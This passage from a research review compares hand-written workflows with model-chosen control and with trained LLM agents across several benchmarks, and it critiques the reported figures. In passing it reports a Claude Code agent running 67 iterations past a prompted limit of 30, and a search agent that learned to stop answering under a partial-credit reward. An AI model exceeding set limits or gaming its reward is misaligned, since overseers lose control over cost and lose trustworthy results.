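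The difference in token use is clearer. The fixed workflow produced the most successes per million tokens with every model. With Sonnet 4.6, planning took about 22,000 tokens per run under the workflow and 1.17 million for the structured agent, which solved one fewer task. Faulty code and misplaced files, which never caused failures in the workflow, caused 50 of the coding agent's 115 failures.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether records of past failures could help. They reran 16 tasks that the structured agent had solved with Gemini 3.1 Pro only after the first round, this time with three relevant failed attempts in the model's context. The agent solved ten in the first round. This overstates the benefit, because they had selected only tasks with no first-round success, and the agent might have solved some of those in the first round of a rerun even without the records.

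A smaller experiment also suggests that the benefit of letting a model revise a workflow depends on the model. *ControlScope* (2026) reports results on 20 tasks for a workflow with and without revisions by a reviewing model. The unrevised workflow solved 13 tasks. It solved 15 or 16 with a reviewer that reasoned before answering, and 10 to 13 with a fast reviewer.

### Workflows that the model writes in advance

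In *AGENTORCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model write the fixed workflows, whereas people wrote the one in the nanophotonics experiment. They started from 650 SOPs based on automations built in Workato, a platform that connects office software such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. For each SOP, they prepared a written description and about five runtime variants (3,220 in total) with different inputs, branches and tool failures.

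In one condition, the model read the description and wrote a complete program, including branches and loops, before seeing any input. The program then handled every variant without calling the model again. In the other condition, the same model saw the input for one variant, made a tool call, read the result and chose the next call. This is like the shop asking a model either to write the refund state machine from the SOP or to handle each refund itself.

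The main score, orchestration accuracy, gives equal weight to two measures. The first is whether the run made the required changes to the records and no others. The second is how well its tool calls matched those of a reference run, based on five pass-or-fail checks that cover tool choice, order, arguments, execution and the branches taken.

| Model | Workflow written in advance | Step-by-step choice | Gap in points | Advance runs that could not be scored |
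|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.11% | 50.78% | 40.67 | 75.09% |
| GPT-4o | 28.09% | 50.12% | 22.03 | 35.40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.23% | 62.16% | 42.93 | 61.34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.01% | 58.99% | 31.98 | 43.51% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.57% | 53.31% | 24.74 | 43.88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.44% | 63.52% | 17.08 | 19.16% |
| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 59.88% | 68.41% | 8.53 | 6.21% |

Step-by-step choice was more accurate than advance workflows for every model. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the gap was about 79% smaller for Claude Opus 5 Thinking, the version of Opus 5 that reasons before answering, than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this compares two selected models, and GLM-5.2, also a recent model, has a wider gap than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap also narrows much less when measured by final accuracy, which requires the right changes and the right final output but not a particular order of steps.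 On that measure, the gap was 25.74 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22.98 for Claude Opus 5 Thinking, although the score for advance workflows rose from 4.32% to 32.33%.

Most of the weaker models' losses came from programs that never ran properly. About 75% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's advance runs produced nothing that could be scored, so they received zero. The rest averaged about 41%, much closer to the model's step-by-step score of 51%. Those runs probably involved easier procedures, so 41% somewhat overstates the model's performance.

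The scoring also gives an invalid program zero on all its variants, whereas a step-by-step run that stops early is scored on what it had done by then. In a variant where no record should change, an agent that does nothing would earn half the marks. These rules may explain why Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 0.00% with advance workflows and 36.93% step by step.

Step-by-step accuracy did not fall on longer procedures, which is surprising because more steps give errors more chances to accumulate. Averaged over 31 models, it was 45.2% on procedures with one or two tool calls and 46.6% on those with six or more, while the accuracy of advance workflows fell from 18.8% to 8.3%. The model that wrote the whole program had to get every argument and every reference between steps right without feedback, while the step-by-step agent could copy an identifier from a result it had already received.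 Short and long procedures may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that errors stop accumulating.

### What the accuracy costs

Step-by-step choice took an average of 23.2 times as many model calls as writing the workflow in advance, across three models. The ratio ranged from 15.4 to 35.4 in a larger set. Much of the difference comes from reuse, because each workflow took one call to write and was then used for about five variants, while the step-by-step agent made three to seven calls on each variant. The ratio would be between three and seven for a workflow used only once, and far larger for one used 10,000 times.

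The number of calls also exaggerates the difference in computation, because a model writes a whole program in one long answer but needs only a short answer to choose a step. Claude Opus 5 Thinking made 18.4 times as many calls when it worked step by step as when it wrote a whole program, but it wrote only about 1.4 times as much text.

Liu and colleagues found three ways to narrow the accuracy gap while keeping the advance workflow's low running cost. One was to have the model build the program piece by piece in an editor that rejects invalid pieces. This raised orchestration accuracy by an average of 9.98 points across six models, without running anything. The effect ranged from a gain of 24.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B to a loss of 6.9 for Qwen3-4B.

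Another approach was to run the finished program, show the model what happened and ask for a revised version. Three rounds of this raised accuracy for all eight models tested, by 6.18 points on average. When the model saw feedback from only two variants of each procedure, accuracy on the other variants still rose by 6.13 points, so the revisions weren't just patches for the cases it had seen. In the three models examined closely, 92.6% of the gain came from repairing invalid programs. Error messages from a checker that didn't run the program produced about three quarters of the gain. The models' main difficulty was therefore specifying arguments and references correctly, more than choosing the right tools.

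The largest average gain came from training. Liu and colleagues trained five models on 3,000 other Workato automations, each paired with a description, and accuracy rose by an average of 12.18 points. Qwen3.8-27B went from 28.57% to 41.96%, still well below the 53.31% it reached when working step by step without the extra training.

### A human workflow as the answer key

The two conditions differ in what the model knows as well as in when it decides. Only the step-by-step agent sees the runtime inputs and the results of earlier calls. To check how much the inputs matter, Liu and colleagues showed them to six models before the models wrote their programs. Average accuracy barely changed, from 22.35% to 22.18%, so the inputs alone don't explain the gap. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of seeing intermediate results from the benefit of choosing steps one at a time. Separating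 the two completely may be impossible, because a fixed program can use an intermediate result only in ways its author specified beforehand.

A deeper limit is that the human-written workflows supply the correct answers, so no model could have beaten them. Their recorded calls scored 98.54% when Liu and colleagues replayed them in their simulator, while the best model scored 68.41%. If the shop's refund program had been one of the 650, its `payments[0]` would have defined the right refund, and an agent that correctly split the money between the credit card and the gift card would have lost marks.

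An agent can get a perfect result and still lose marks for the tool calls it made along the way. One unnecessary lookup changes the number and order of calls, which fails at least three of the five checks on the tool sequence and limits the run's score to 70% at most. Liu and colleagues argue that this strictness is justified because a company's procedure is part of the task, for example when an approval has to come before a payment. Such scoring is reasonable for measuring whether a model can follow an SOP, but it means that the study compares two ways of reproducing a human workflow and does not show whether a model's own choices could improve on it.

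### The same rules in code and in a prompt

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, report a large advantage for human-written workflows. In their system, a program fixes the whole path and calls a model only for limited jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from a list that already meets the requirements. They tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that requires planning a trip within a budget and following common-sense rules, such as returning to the city of departure. With Claude Sonnet 4, 35.56% of the workflow's plans satisfied every requirement. The figure for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents, was 18.00%.

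The two numbers may come from different sets of queries. Qiu and colleagues say they used TravelPlanner's 1,000 test queries, but neither one run on 1,000 queries nor an average of three such runs can give a success rate of 35.56%. Solving 64 of the benchmark's 180 validation queries would give that rate. *ATLAS* (2025) reports 23.33% for its own system on the validation queries with the same model, which may be the fairer comparison. Both papers report identical results for another baseline, EvoAgent, which suggests that Qiu and colleagues copied at least some of the baseline results instead of rerunning the systems.

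Other figures are also hard to reconcile. Qiu and colleagues count only 11 violations of common-sense rules by their workflow, yet in their main results 45.56% of its plans break at least one such rule. The workflow plausibly performs better here, but how much better is uncertain.

The most useful experiment by Qiu and colleagues tests whether the workflow did better only because it contained more knowledge. They put all the workflow's rules into the prompts of three model-controlled systems and ran 100 tasks. The best of the three, ATLAS, scored 24.50, and the workflow scored 37.20. A model with the rule against repeated restaurants in its prompt can still break it on day five, whereas the program removes every restaurant it has already used from the list. However, the scores are hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues define the score as the average share of requirements met, but by that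 definition their main results would give the workflow about 71. The experiment supports the view that enforcing rules helps more than just including them in the prompt, but it doesn't show how much more.

The workflow broke more of the requirements that came from the user's request, such as a cuisine or a budget, than ATLAS did (336 versus 265). Qiu and colleagues had concentrated their checks on the implicit rules and say that further checks would close the gap. Fixed workflows usually have this weakness because they enforce only what their designers thought to include.

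The workflow's advantage also shrank on less predictable tasks. In ALFWorld, where simulated household chores follow a few templates, the workflow completed 130 of 134 tasks and an agent that chose its own steps completed 122. On 30 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the workflow completed 17 and the agent 13. Both failed at growing plants and at genetics, where the procedure depends on what the experimenter discovers along the way.

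Code can enforce a rule without a fixed workflow around it. Qiu and colleagues also describe a system that diagnoses memory failures on servers. One of its steps copies a server's memory, which briefly freezes the server, so code blocks the copy while customers are still using the machine. This step went wrong about six times a quarter before they added the check, and never afterwards. The same check could be used with a model that picks its own steps, like the gate in LedgerAgent. Other designs instead restrict what the model sees. *One Step at a Time* (2026), for example, describes a design that gives an agent its SOP in single steps.

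### After an error

Recovering from errors is one of the main advantages claimed for model-chosen control, and Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *CAX-Agent*, tested it separately. Their system writes scripts for MAPDL, a program that engineers use to simulate how objects bend, vibrate or conduct heat. They ran 50 simple tasks three times under each of three recovery policies. The policies differed in what happened after a script failed:

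- With no recovery, the run ended. The completion rate was 69.3%.
- With rules, code matched the error log against four known problems, edited the script accordingly and ran it once more. The completion rate was 77.3%.
- With model-chosen recovery, the model read the error log and rewrote the script. The completion rate was 92.7%.

A run counted as complete if it produced at least one image of the results, which is a lenient standard. But two people also rated the images without knowing which policy had produced them, and they ranked the policies in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 4, the main rater's averages were 3.59 for the model, 3.17 for the rules and 2.74 for no recovery. The difference between the rules and no recovery was not statistically significant.

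But the model had more chances. The rules allowed one retry, while code forced the model to make up to three more attempts if it tried to stop after a failure. Compared with no recovery, the single retry rescued about 12 of 46 failed runs, or 26%. If every retry had the same success rate, three would have raised completion to about 88%, only five points below the model. The same four rules would probably do worse on a second and third attempt, since they would often repeat an edit that had just failed. Some of the model's lead is therefore real, but Lin and colleagues could have measured it better by giving both policies the same number of retries. The winning policy was also a hybrid, because the model chose the repair and code prevented it from stopping early.

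In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) found an even larger advantage when the model chose how to repair code. They made 130 broken versions of the code from five published social science studies, with errors ranging from wrong file names to missing parts of the analysis. A repair counted only if the code again produced the original results.

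Shah and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder in a fixed loop, in which a program sent the model a script and its error log, ran the script it returned and repeated this up to five times. With the most informative prompt, the model repaired 53% to 55% of cases, depending on their difficulty. They then ran the same model inside two coding agents, where it could choose which files to read and edit and when to rerun the analysis. It repaired 69% to 82% of cases in OpenCode and 82% to 96% in Claude Code.

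These agents had other advantages besides choosing their steps. They could inspect the whole project directly and had 20 minutes instead of five rounds. The correct outputs were also stored in the same container, although the logs showed that no agent read them before finishing its repair. Claude Code and OpenCode used the same model and let it choose its steps, yet Claude Code repaired 13 to 15 percentage points more cases. That gap is about as large as OpenCode's 15-point lead over the fixed loop on the hardest cases, so the harness can matter about as much as the kind of control.

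### One loop or many agents

A hand-designed structure can also contain agents that choose their own steps. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares two such structures for translating a large particle physics program from Fortran to C++. In the first, an author agent translates files and a reviewer agent checks them in a loop. In the second, one agent selects files, many translate them in parallel, and another combines and tests the results.

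The closest comparison ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code both as a loop and as a multi-agent workflow. Both translated the same 15 files in 69 minutes, but the loop cost $17.76 and the workflow $43.68. Dhruv and colleagues explain that the workflow cost more because every parallel agent had to read the same background material before translating its small file.

This cheap run of the loop had used notes from an earlier Claude Code experiment, with an instruction to skip a difficult directory. A second run without the notes completed 13 files at $1.88 each, still about a third less than the multi-agent workflow's $2.91 per file. The workflow had also skipped the directory. With so few runs, the exact saving is uncertain.

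People designed both structures in advance, and the agents in both chose their own actions within their roles, so this comparison doesn't test fixed steps against model-chosen ones. It does show that more hand-written structure doesn't necessarily reduce token use. The fixed workflow for nanophotonics saved tokens because it called the planning model only once per round, whereas the more structured system here called many agents that each needed a long introduction.

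Dhruv and colleagues also compared limits in code with limits in a prompt. Their program, CodeScribe, ran the author-reviewer loop and cut off any agent that reached its maximum number of iterations. The Claude Code version only told the agents about the limits. One of its agents ran for 67 iterations despite a limit of 30, while no CodeScribe agent exceeded its limit. With Opus 5, CodeScribe also cost $0.95 to $1.07 per file, compared with $1.18 to $1.88 for the Claude Code version. The two programs also differ in their tools and in how they reuse earlier text, so enforcing the limits may explain only part of the saving.

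Like the order with two payments, one Fortran file presented a case that the specification didn't cover. The file defined four levels of numerical precision, and nobody had said how to express them in C++. Even with the same model and harness, runs handled this differently. Two of the three Opus 5 runs in CodeScribe gave each level a proper numerical type, while the third used placeholder numbers. Both versions passed every test because the translated code never used these definitions, so passing didn't indicate which choice was better. The first run in Claude Code, which used the cheaper model Sonnet 5 to select files and Opus 5 to combine the results, flagged the file for a human instead.

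### Control without training for the task

None of these experiments trained a model to control the task it was tested on. The researchers put each model in a workflow or a loop with whatever general experience of tool use its developers had given it. The results therefore measure how well a model controls a task before such training. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse when it chose its own steps, but it might have done better after practising on a few thousand simulated designs. FlowSteer's workflow designer, for example, improved greatly with reinforcement learning.

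Using the same model for both kinds of control doesn't make the comparison neutral either. A model trained extensively in loops of action and result has an advantage there and may have had little practice at writing a complete Workato program. Comparing older models with newer ones doesn't isolate the effect of training for control, because newer models also differ in size, data and general ability. Experiments with a separate controller, such as *LoopArena* (2026), can at least change the model that directs the work while keeping the agent that does it the same.

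Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of training, but trained their models only to write workflows in advance. They could have used the same 3,000 automations to train another copy of each model to choose its steps at run time. Comparing the two trained copies with each other and with the original would separate the benefit of training from the benefit of choosing steps at run time. To find out whether either copy could do better than the people who wrote the automations, they would also need to score the results without defining the human workflow as correct.

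## Experiments that train an agent to choose its own steps

A model that manages a task badly from instructions alone may manage it well after thousands of scored attempts. Most training experiments compare the trained model with the same model before training. This comparison shows whether training helped, but not whether the trained model makes better decisions than a hard-coded program would. Testing that also requires a workflow with the same base model and tools and similar amounts of training and computation, and few studies include one.

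### One round of training

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each run with the others. In the shop, one round might go like this:

1. The program picks a task, such as the return of a $25 item from the order with two payments.
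2. The current model runs the loop four times. It samples its words at random, so the runs differ. A simulator executes the tool calls of each run on a separate copy of the shop's database.
3. A scoring program gives a reward of 1 to each run that leaves the database in the correct state and 0 to the others.
4. The training program converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each run did than the group.
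5. It adjusts the model so that the text it wrote in runs with a positive advantage becomes likelier, and the text it wrote in the other runs becomes less likely.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, write the advantage of run *i* as

*Aᵢ* = ( *rᵢ* − mean(*r*) ) / std(*r*)

where *rᵢ* is the run's reward, and mean(*r*) and std(*r*) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one run refunds the gift card correctly and three refund the credit card, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The successful run gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed run gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three runs had succeeded, each would have got only +0.58, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

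If all four runs succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that task. Tasks that the model rarely solves therefore need larger groups of runs. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 4% chance of at least one success in four runs, a 15% chance in 16 and a 47% chance in 64. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, used 64 runs per task to train an Nvidia model on software repair. They first had the model try each task 16 times, then removed the tasks it always solved and 90% of those it never solved.

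GRPO also limits how much one round can change the model. As before, ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, here for a single token (a word or part of a word). The training program maximises the smaller of ρ*A* and the same product with ρ limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once the probability of a token in a successful run has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the quantity being maximised. A separate penalty helps keep the model close to a reference model, usually its starting version.

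The training loss should include only tokens that the model wrote. The record of a run also contains order details, web pages and error messages from the tools, and training on those would teach the model to predict a database's contents. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy was 43.1% when the loss excluded the retrieved text and 34.3% when it was included.

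In the basic method, every token in a run gets the same advantage. If the successful refund run included a pointless second lookup, training makes that lookup more likely too. The effect tends to cancel out over many tasks, because pointless lookups also appear in failed runs, but it slows learning.

### Learning from recorded runs

Imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, is simpler. Developers collect recordings of good runs, from people or from a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce each action given the history before it. Every token in a recording is a target for the model to reproduce, whereas a GRPO run yields a single score. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the field as moving from prompting to imitation and then to learning from rewards in their survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*. They expect production systems to combine all three.

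Imitation doesn't teach a model to handle situations that are missing from the recordings. If every refund in the shop's recordings went through at the first attempt, the model never sees what to do when the payment system rejects one. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes, and the score reflects how it handled them. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions the model already takes sometimes, whereas a recording can show it an action it would never have tried. Developers therefore often start with a short period of imitation and continue with reinforcement learning.

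### Scoring parts of a run

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a reward more informative than success or failure. They had GPT-5 write a checklist for each turn of synthetic conversations between users and tool-using agents. Each item is a weighted yes-or-no question, and some items count only after others have been met. A smaller model judged the items during training.

For the $25 return, a checklist might give 0.2 for looking up the order, 0.3 for obtaining the customer's confirmation and 0.5 for refunding the gift card. An agent that skipped only the confirmation would score 0.7 out of 1, though it would lose no points on τ-bench.

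The training program must then assign credit to the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues compared using one advantage for the whole run, one for each turn, and one for each step. With step-level credit, the agent improved fastest at first, but training collapsed earliest and most severely. With credit for the whole run, it improved slowest at first but kept improving. They attribute these differences to noise, since both the judge and the simulated tools make errors. A wrong verdict on one item hardly changes the average for a run, but it can reverse the credit for a single step. They expect step-level credit to become more useful with better judges.

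They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model by imitation on 8,000 conversations, and trained it further in two ways on the same set of about 8,000 harder ones. The table gives scores out of 100 on four tests of tool use. BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Training | τ²-bench | BFCL, multi-turn | BFCL, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial imitation only | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
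| More imitation, harder conversations | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, same conversations | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |

Both kinds of training started from the same model and used the same conversations, but reinforcement learning also used GPT-5's checklists, a judge's verdicts at every step, and 64 processors for 680 hours. Some of its advantage may come from this extra information and computation.

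On τ²-bench, the trained model still scored below an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which scored 32.0 without this training. When Zhang and colleagues trained that reasoning model on 5,000 conversations from the benchmark's airline and retail domains, reinforcement learning raised its score to 41.4, while imitation raised it only to 32.8. Its score on the telecom domain, whose tools were not in the training data, rose from 22.4 to 37.0, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar tools.

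A checklist also brings back part of the workflow, because it lists the steps a good run contains, which GPT-5 derived from a recorded run. The model can skip a step but loses reward if it does, so this isn't strictly end-to-end training. That is probably an advantage for organizations that care about following a set process.

### Training only the planner

Li and colleagues ran one of the cleanest tests of what training adds, because they trained only the planner in their system, AgentFlow, and kept the other modules fixed. In each turn, the planner sets a sub-goal and picks a tool, an executor calls it, and a verifier judges whether the system has enough information. When it does, or when the turns run out, a generator writes the answer. All four modules start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The planner's reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and every turn in a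 run gets the same reward.

They compared four planners on six benchmarks of search, general assistance and mathematics:

| Planner | Average accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 38.5% | |
| GPT-4o, a much stronger model, no further training | 44.3% | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to imitate GPT-4o's runs | 19.5% | −19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 55.7% | +17.2 |

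The other modules stayed the same, so the differences must come from the planner. A small planner trained in this system beat a much larger one that wasn't by more than 11 points. The planner also writes the sub-goals and chooses what information each tool receives, so the gain doesn't come only from picking better tools.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to imitation itself, arguing that copying an expert's tokens doesn't teach a planner to recover from errors. That explanation seems too general, because imitation did well in the chemistry and software experiments described below. GPT-4o was a better planner than the untrained Qwen model, so a reasonable copy of it should have scored between the two. Instead, the planner's accuracy fell to half its original level, which suggests that this particular training damaged it, perhaps by fitting it too closely to a narrow set of examples.

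Comparisons with other systems reflect differences in design as well as training. AgentFlow averaged 57.3% on four search benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for AutoGen, a system of cooperating agents with hand-written coordination and the same base model. AgentFlow already averaged 47.2% before training, so about a third of its 15-point lead comes from differences in design. On three mathematics benchmarks, the untrained AgentFlow and AutoGen both averaged about 32%, and training raised AgentFlow's average to 51.5%.

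Training also changed which tools the planner used. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's share of its tool calls fell from 66% to 11%, while Wikipedia's rose from zero to 60%. Accuracy rose only from 76% to 80%. A designer who noticed this pattern could write a rule that sends medical questions to Wikipedia. Testing that rule would show how much of the four-point gain it could achieve.

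AgentFlow is a hybrid because code fixes the order of the modules and a separate verifier decides when to stop. Its planner resembles the trained controllers that direct frozen models, except that it starts from the same model as the other modules.

### Moonshot AI's case against workflows

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) argues for removing the hand-written structure altogether. It says workflows are tied to particular model versions and need manual updates whenever the models or the environment change. Imitation needs recorded demonstrations, which are hard to produce for long tasks and go out of date when the tools change. Moonshot AI therefore trained a single model end to end to plan, search, browse and run code. The agent took an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and visited more than 200 web addresses.

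The reward depended on the outcome, with a discount for length. In a correct run of *T* steps, step *i* received *r* × γ^(*T* − *i*), where *r* is the final reward and γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.95, the first action gets 63% of the reward in a 10-step run but only 38% in a 20-step run. This encourages the model to find shorter sequences of steps without anyone specifying them.

The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic fields, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot AI attributed nearly all of the increase to reinforcement learning and in June 2025 called the result state of the art, but later models have scored far higher.

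Tripling a score is strong evidence that training worked. It is little evidence of how the trained agent compares with workflows, because Moonshot AI excluded workflows built from several leading models. The company's stated reason was that it was evaluating what a model can do. The relevant baseline would have been a fixed research procedure running on the same Kimi model.

Trained agents also need maintenance. When a better model comes out, a team can put it into an existing workflow and rerun the tests, but updating a trained agent would mean repeating the reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI also kept a hand-written context manager, which discards documents the agent no longer needs. This let single runs extend beyond 50 rounds, whereas a simple agent could run out of context within ten.

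### Trained search against a fixed pipeline

Search-R1 compares a fixed workflow with a trained agent. In the workflow, code searches Wikipedia once with the user's question and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then answers. In the trained agent, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer. Both use the same search system, which returns three passages per search. Jin and colleagues tested them on seven sets of factual questions and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

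The headline result is a 41% relative improvement with Qwen2.5-7B, from 30.4% to 43.1%, but the two scores come from different versions of the model. The pipeline used the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions, because the raw version couldn't follow them, while the best trained agent started from the raw version. The agent that started from the tuned version scored 38.5%, so the like-for-like gain is about 8 points.

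| Control | No training for these questions | Reinforcement learning on such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Code searches once, then the model answers | 30.4% | Not tested |
| The model decides when to search | 20.6% (Search-o1, a prompted agent) | 38.5% |

Before training, the model did worse when it controlled the search than when code controlled it. After training, it did better. But the agent was trained on about 170,000 questions, according to *s3* (2025), a later paper on search agents, while the pipeline's model had no such training. Jin and colleagues did not use the same questions to train a model to answer from the passages that the pipeline retrieves, so it is unclear how much of the 8 points comes from better decisions about searching and how much from practice at giving short answers in the expected form.

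The results by question type suggest that the decisions do matter. Three of the seven sets contain questions that can usually be answered from one good passage. On those, the like-for-like agent averaged 46.7% and the pipeline 44.2%. The other four require facts from several places, as when a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director. There the agent averaged about 32% and the pipeline 20%. A pipeline that searches only once can't find the director's name and then use it to look up the birthplace. Practice at answering would presumably have helped on both types. A fixed workflow that searches twice, with the model writing the second query, might close part of the gap.

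In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran Search-R1 with different training methods, and one of the resulting agents behaved much like a hard-coded workflow. Trained with PPO, which uses a second model to estimate how well a run should go, the agent averaged 1.96 searches on simple questions and 1.98 on complicated ones. It had apparently learned to search twice almost regardless of the question. Trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, it averaged 1.02 and 1.68 searches, with about the same accuracy. An agent with learned control can adapt the number of steps to the task, but whether it does so depends partly on the training method.

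Their other results show that training can be fragile. When they rewarded partial overlap with the correct answer instead of an exact match, the agent gradually stopped answering, because no answer and a wrong answer both earned zero. They fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from a run's reward if it had no search and another 0.1 if it had no answer. A fixed pipeline can't skip either step, since its code always searches and requests an answer. Both Jin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found GRPO less stable than PPO. Xu and colleagues' improvements together raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 44.2%, only slightly above the 43.1% that Jin and colleagues had reported for their best version.

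Search-R1 was trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on the live web, where pages may be irrelevant, blocked or out of date. A training batch could trigger about 4,096 searches and page requests at once, so they built a cluster of 50 servers to handle them and reused the results of recent identical searches. They report improvements of up to 28.9 points over prompted agents and up to 7.2 points over agents trained with a fixed collection of documents.

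Both figures are the largest gains on any benchmark, so the typical gain is smaller. The advantage over other trained agents is much smaller, which suggests that most of the 28.9 points comes from training in general and relatively little from the live web. Zheng and colleagues describe the prompted agents as following predefined workflows, but no code enforced those workflows, so the result is stronger evidence for training than against coded workflows.

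### One policy against tree search

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned systems. Both answer chemistry questions that need two to six dependent tool calls, such as finding a compound's database number and using it to look up the molecular weight. The older system, CheMatAgent, uses one model to choose tools and another to fill in their arguments. It searches a tree of possible calls, guided by two more trained models that score the steps and the answers. Dariani and colleagues replaced the four models and the tree search with a single model that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues.

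On 200 test questions, the single model chose tools more accurately than the tree search. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary calls, was 95.8 with Qwen2.5-7B and 95.9 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 90.8 and 92.5 for the strongest comparable version of the tree search. The single model also gave slightly more correct final answers with Qwen (68.5% against 67.3%), but the tree search gave more with Llama (72.3% against 64.0%).

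The two systems differed in their harness (the prompt and the program around the model) as well as their training, although Dariani and colleagues say that they varied only the training. The untrained Qwen model scored 50.6 for tool choice in CheMatAgent's harness and 85.6 in the new one. The new harness therefore added 35 points, and training added about ten. The tree search might also have done better in the new harness. The single model has the advantage of needing only one continuous run per question, while tree search needs more computation as the tree grows.

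A second experiment used the new harness throughout and changed only the training. It included a third model, Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: tool F1 | Correct answers | Llama-3.1-8B: tool F1 | Correct answers | Qwen3-4B: tool F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 54.0% | 51.3 | 24.5% | 80.2 | 53.0% |
| Imitation | 93.5 | 65.5% | 94.8 | 69.5% | 93.4 | 65.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.1 | 60.0% | 94.5 | 62.5% | 84.5 | 57.0% |
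| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 95.8 | 68.5% | 95.9 | 64.0% | 95.7 | 68.0% |

On the chemistry benchmark, imitation alone beat reinforcement learning alone with every model, the opposite of the AgentFlow result. The models in the two experiments imitated very different examples. The chemistry benchmark supplies a validated sequence of tool calls for each training question, so a model that reproduces the sequence will be correct. AgentFlow's planner imitated GPT-4o's runs in a system where the best next step depended on how the other modules had responded.

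The reward in the chemistry study also came from the validated sequence. It depended on how well the model's calls and arguments matched that sequence, regardless of the final answer. With Llama, reinforcement learning after imitation improved the choice of tools by about one point but reduced correct answers from 69.5% to 64.0%. The drop was 11 questions out of 200 and could partly be chance, but the reward included nothing to prevent it. A version of the matching rule that didn't penalise extra calls led one model to make about 18 calls per question when three would do.

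Dariani and colleagues give an example in which the model misnames an argument, receives an error message and repeats the call correctly. They argue that the model can't have learned this by imitation, because the recorded sequences contain only successful calls. Reinforcement learning is a plausible source, but the original model may already have been able to correct a call after an error message. Counting such corrections before and after each stage of training would show where the ability came from.

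### Repairing software in a pipeline and in a loop

Software repair allows a fuller comparison because researchers have trained models for both kinds of control and tested them on the same problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. A repair counts if the corrected program passes tests that the agent hasn't seen.

Agentless repairs bugs with a fixed pipeline. One step finds the files that probably contain the bug, another edits them, and a third writes tests that should fail before the repair and pass after it. The pipeline can produce many candidate repairs and use the tests to choose one. SWE-agent gives the model a set of tools and a suggested procedure, then lets it explore the code, make changes, run tests and return to earlier stages until it decides to submit.

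*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists two results for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 50.8% of the problems in an Agentless pipeline and 49.0% in SWE-agent. The pipeline generated 40 repairs and 40 tests per problem, while SWE-agent had one attempt. One attempt can include dozens of model calls, so it isn't clear which used more computation. The near tie suggests that, with this model, an experienced programmer's routine combined with many samples could match free exploration.

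Yang and colleagues then trained a 72-billion-parameter model, Kimi-Dev, for the pipeline. Training inside a pipeline makes credit assignment easier. A repair either passes the tests or fails, and the training program knows exactly which output to reward, whereas a free-running agent may take a hundred steps before anyone knows whether it succeeded. The training had three stages:

- In the first, the model read about 150 billion tokens of material on software repair.
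- In the second, it imitated the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, on repair and test-writing tasks.
- In the third, it practised editing code through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 or 0 from running the tests.

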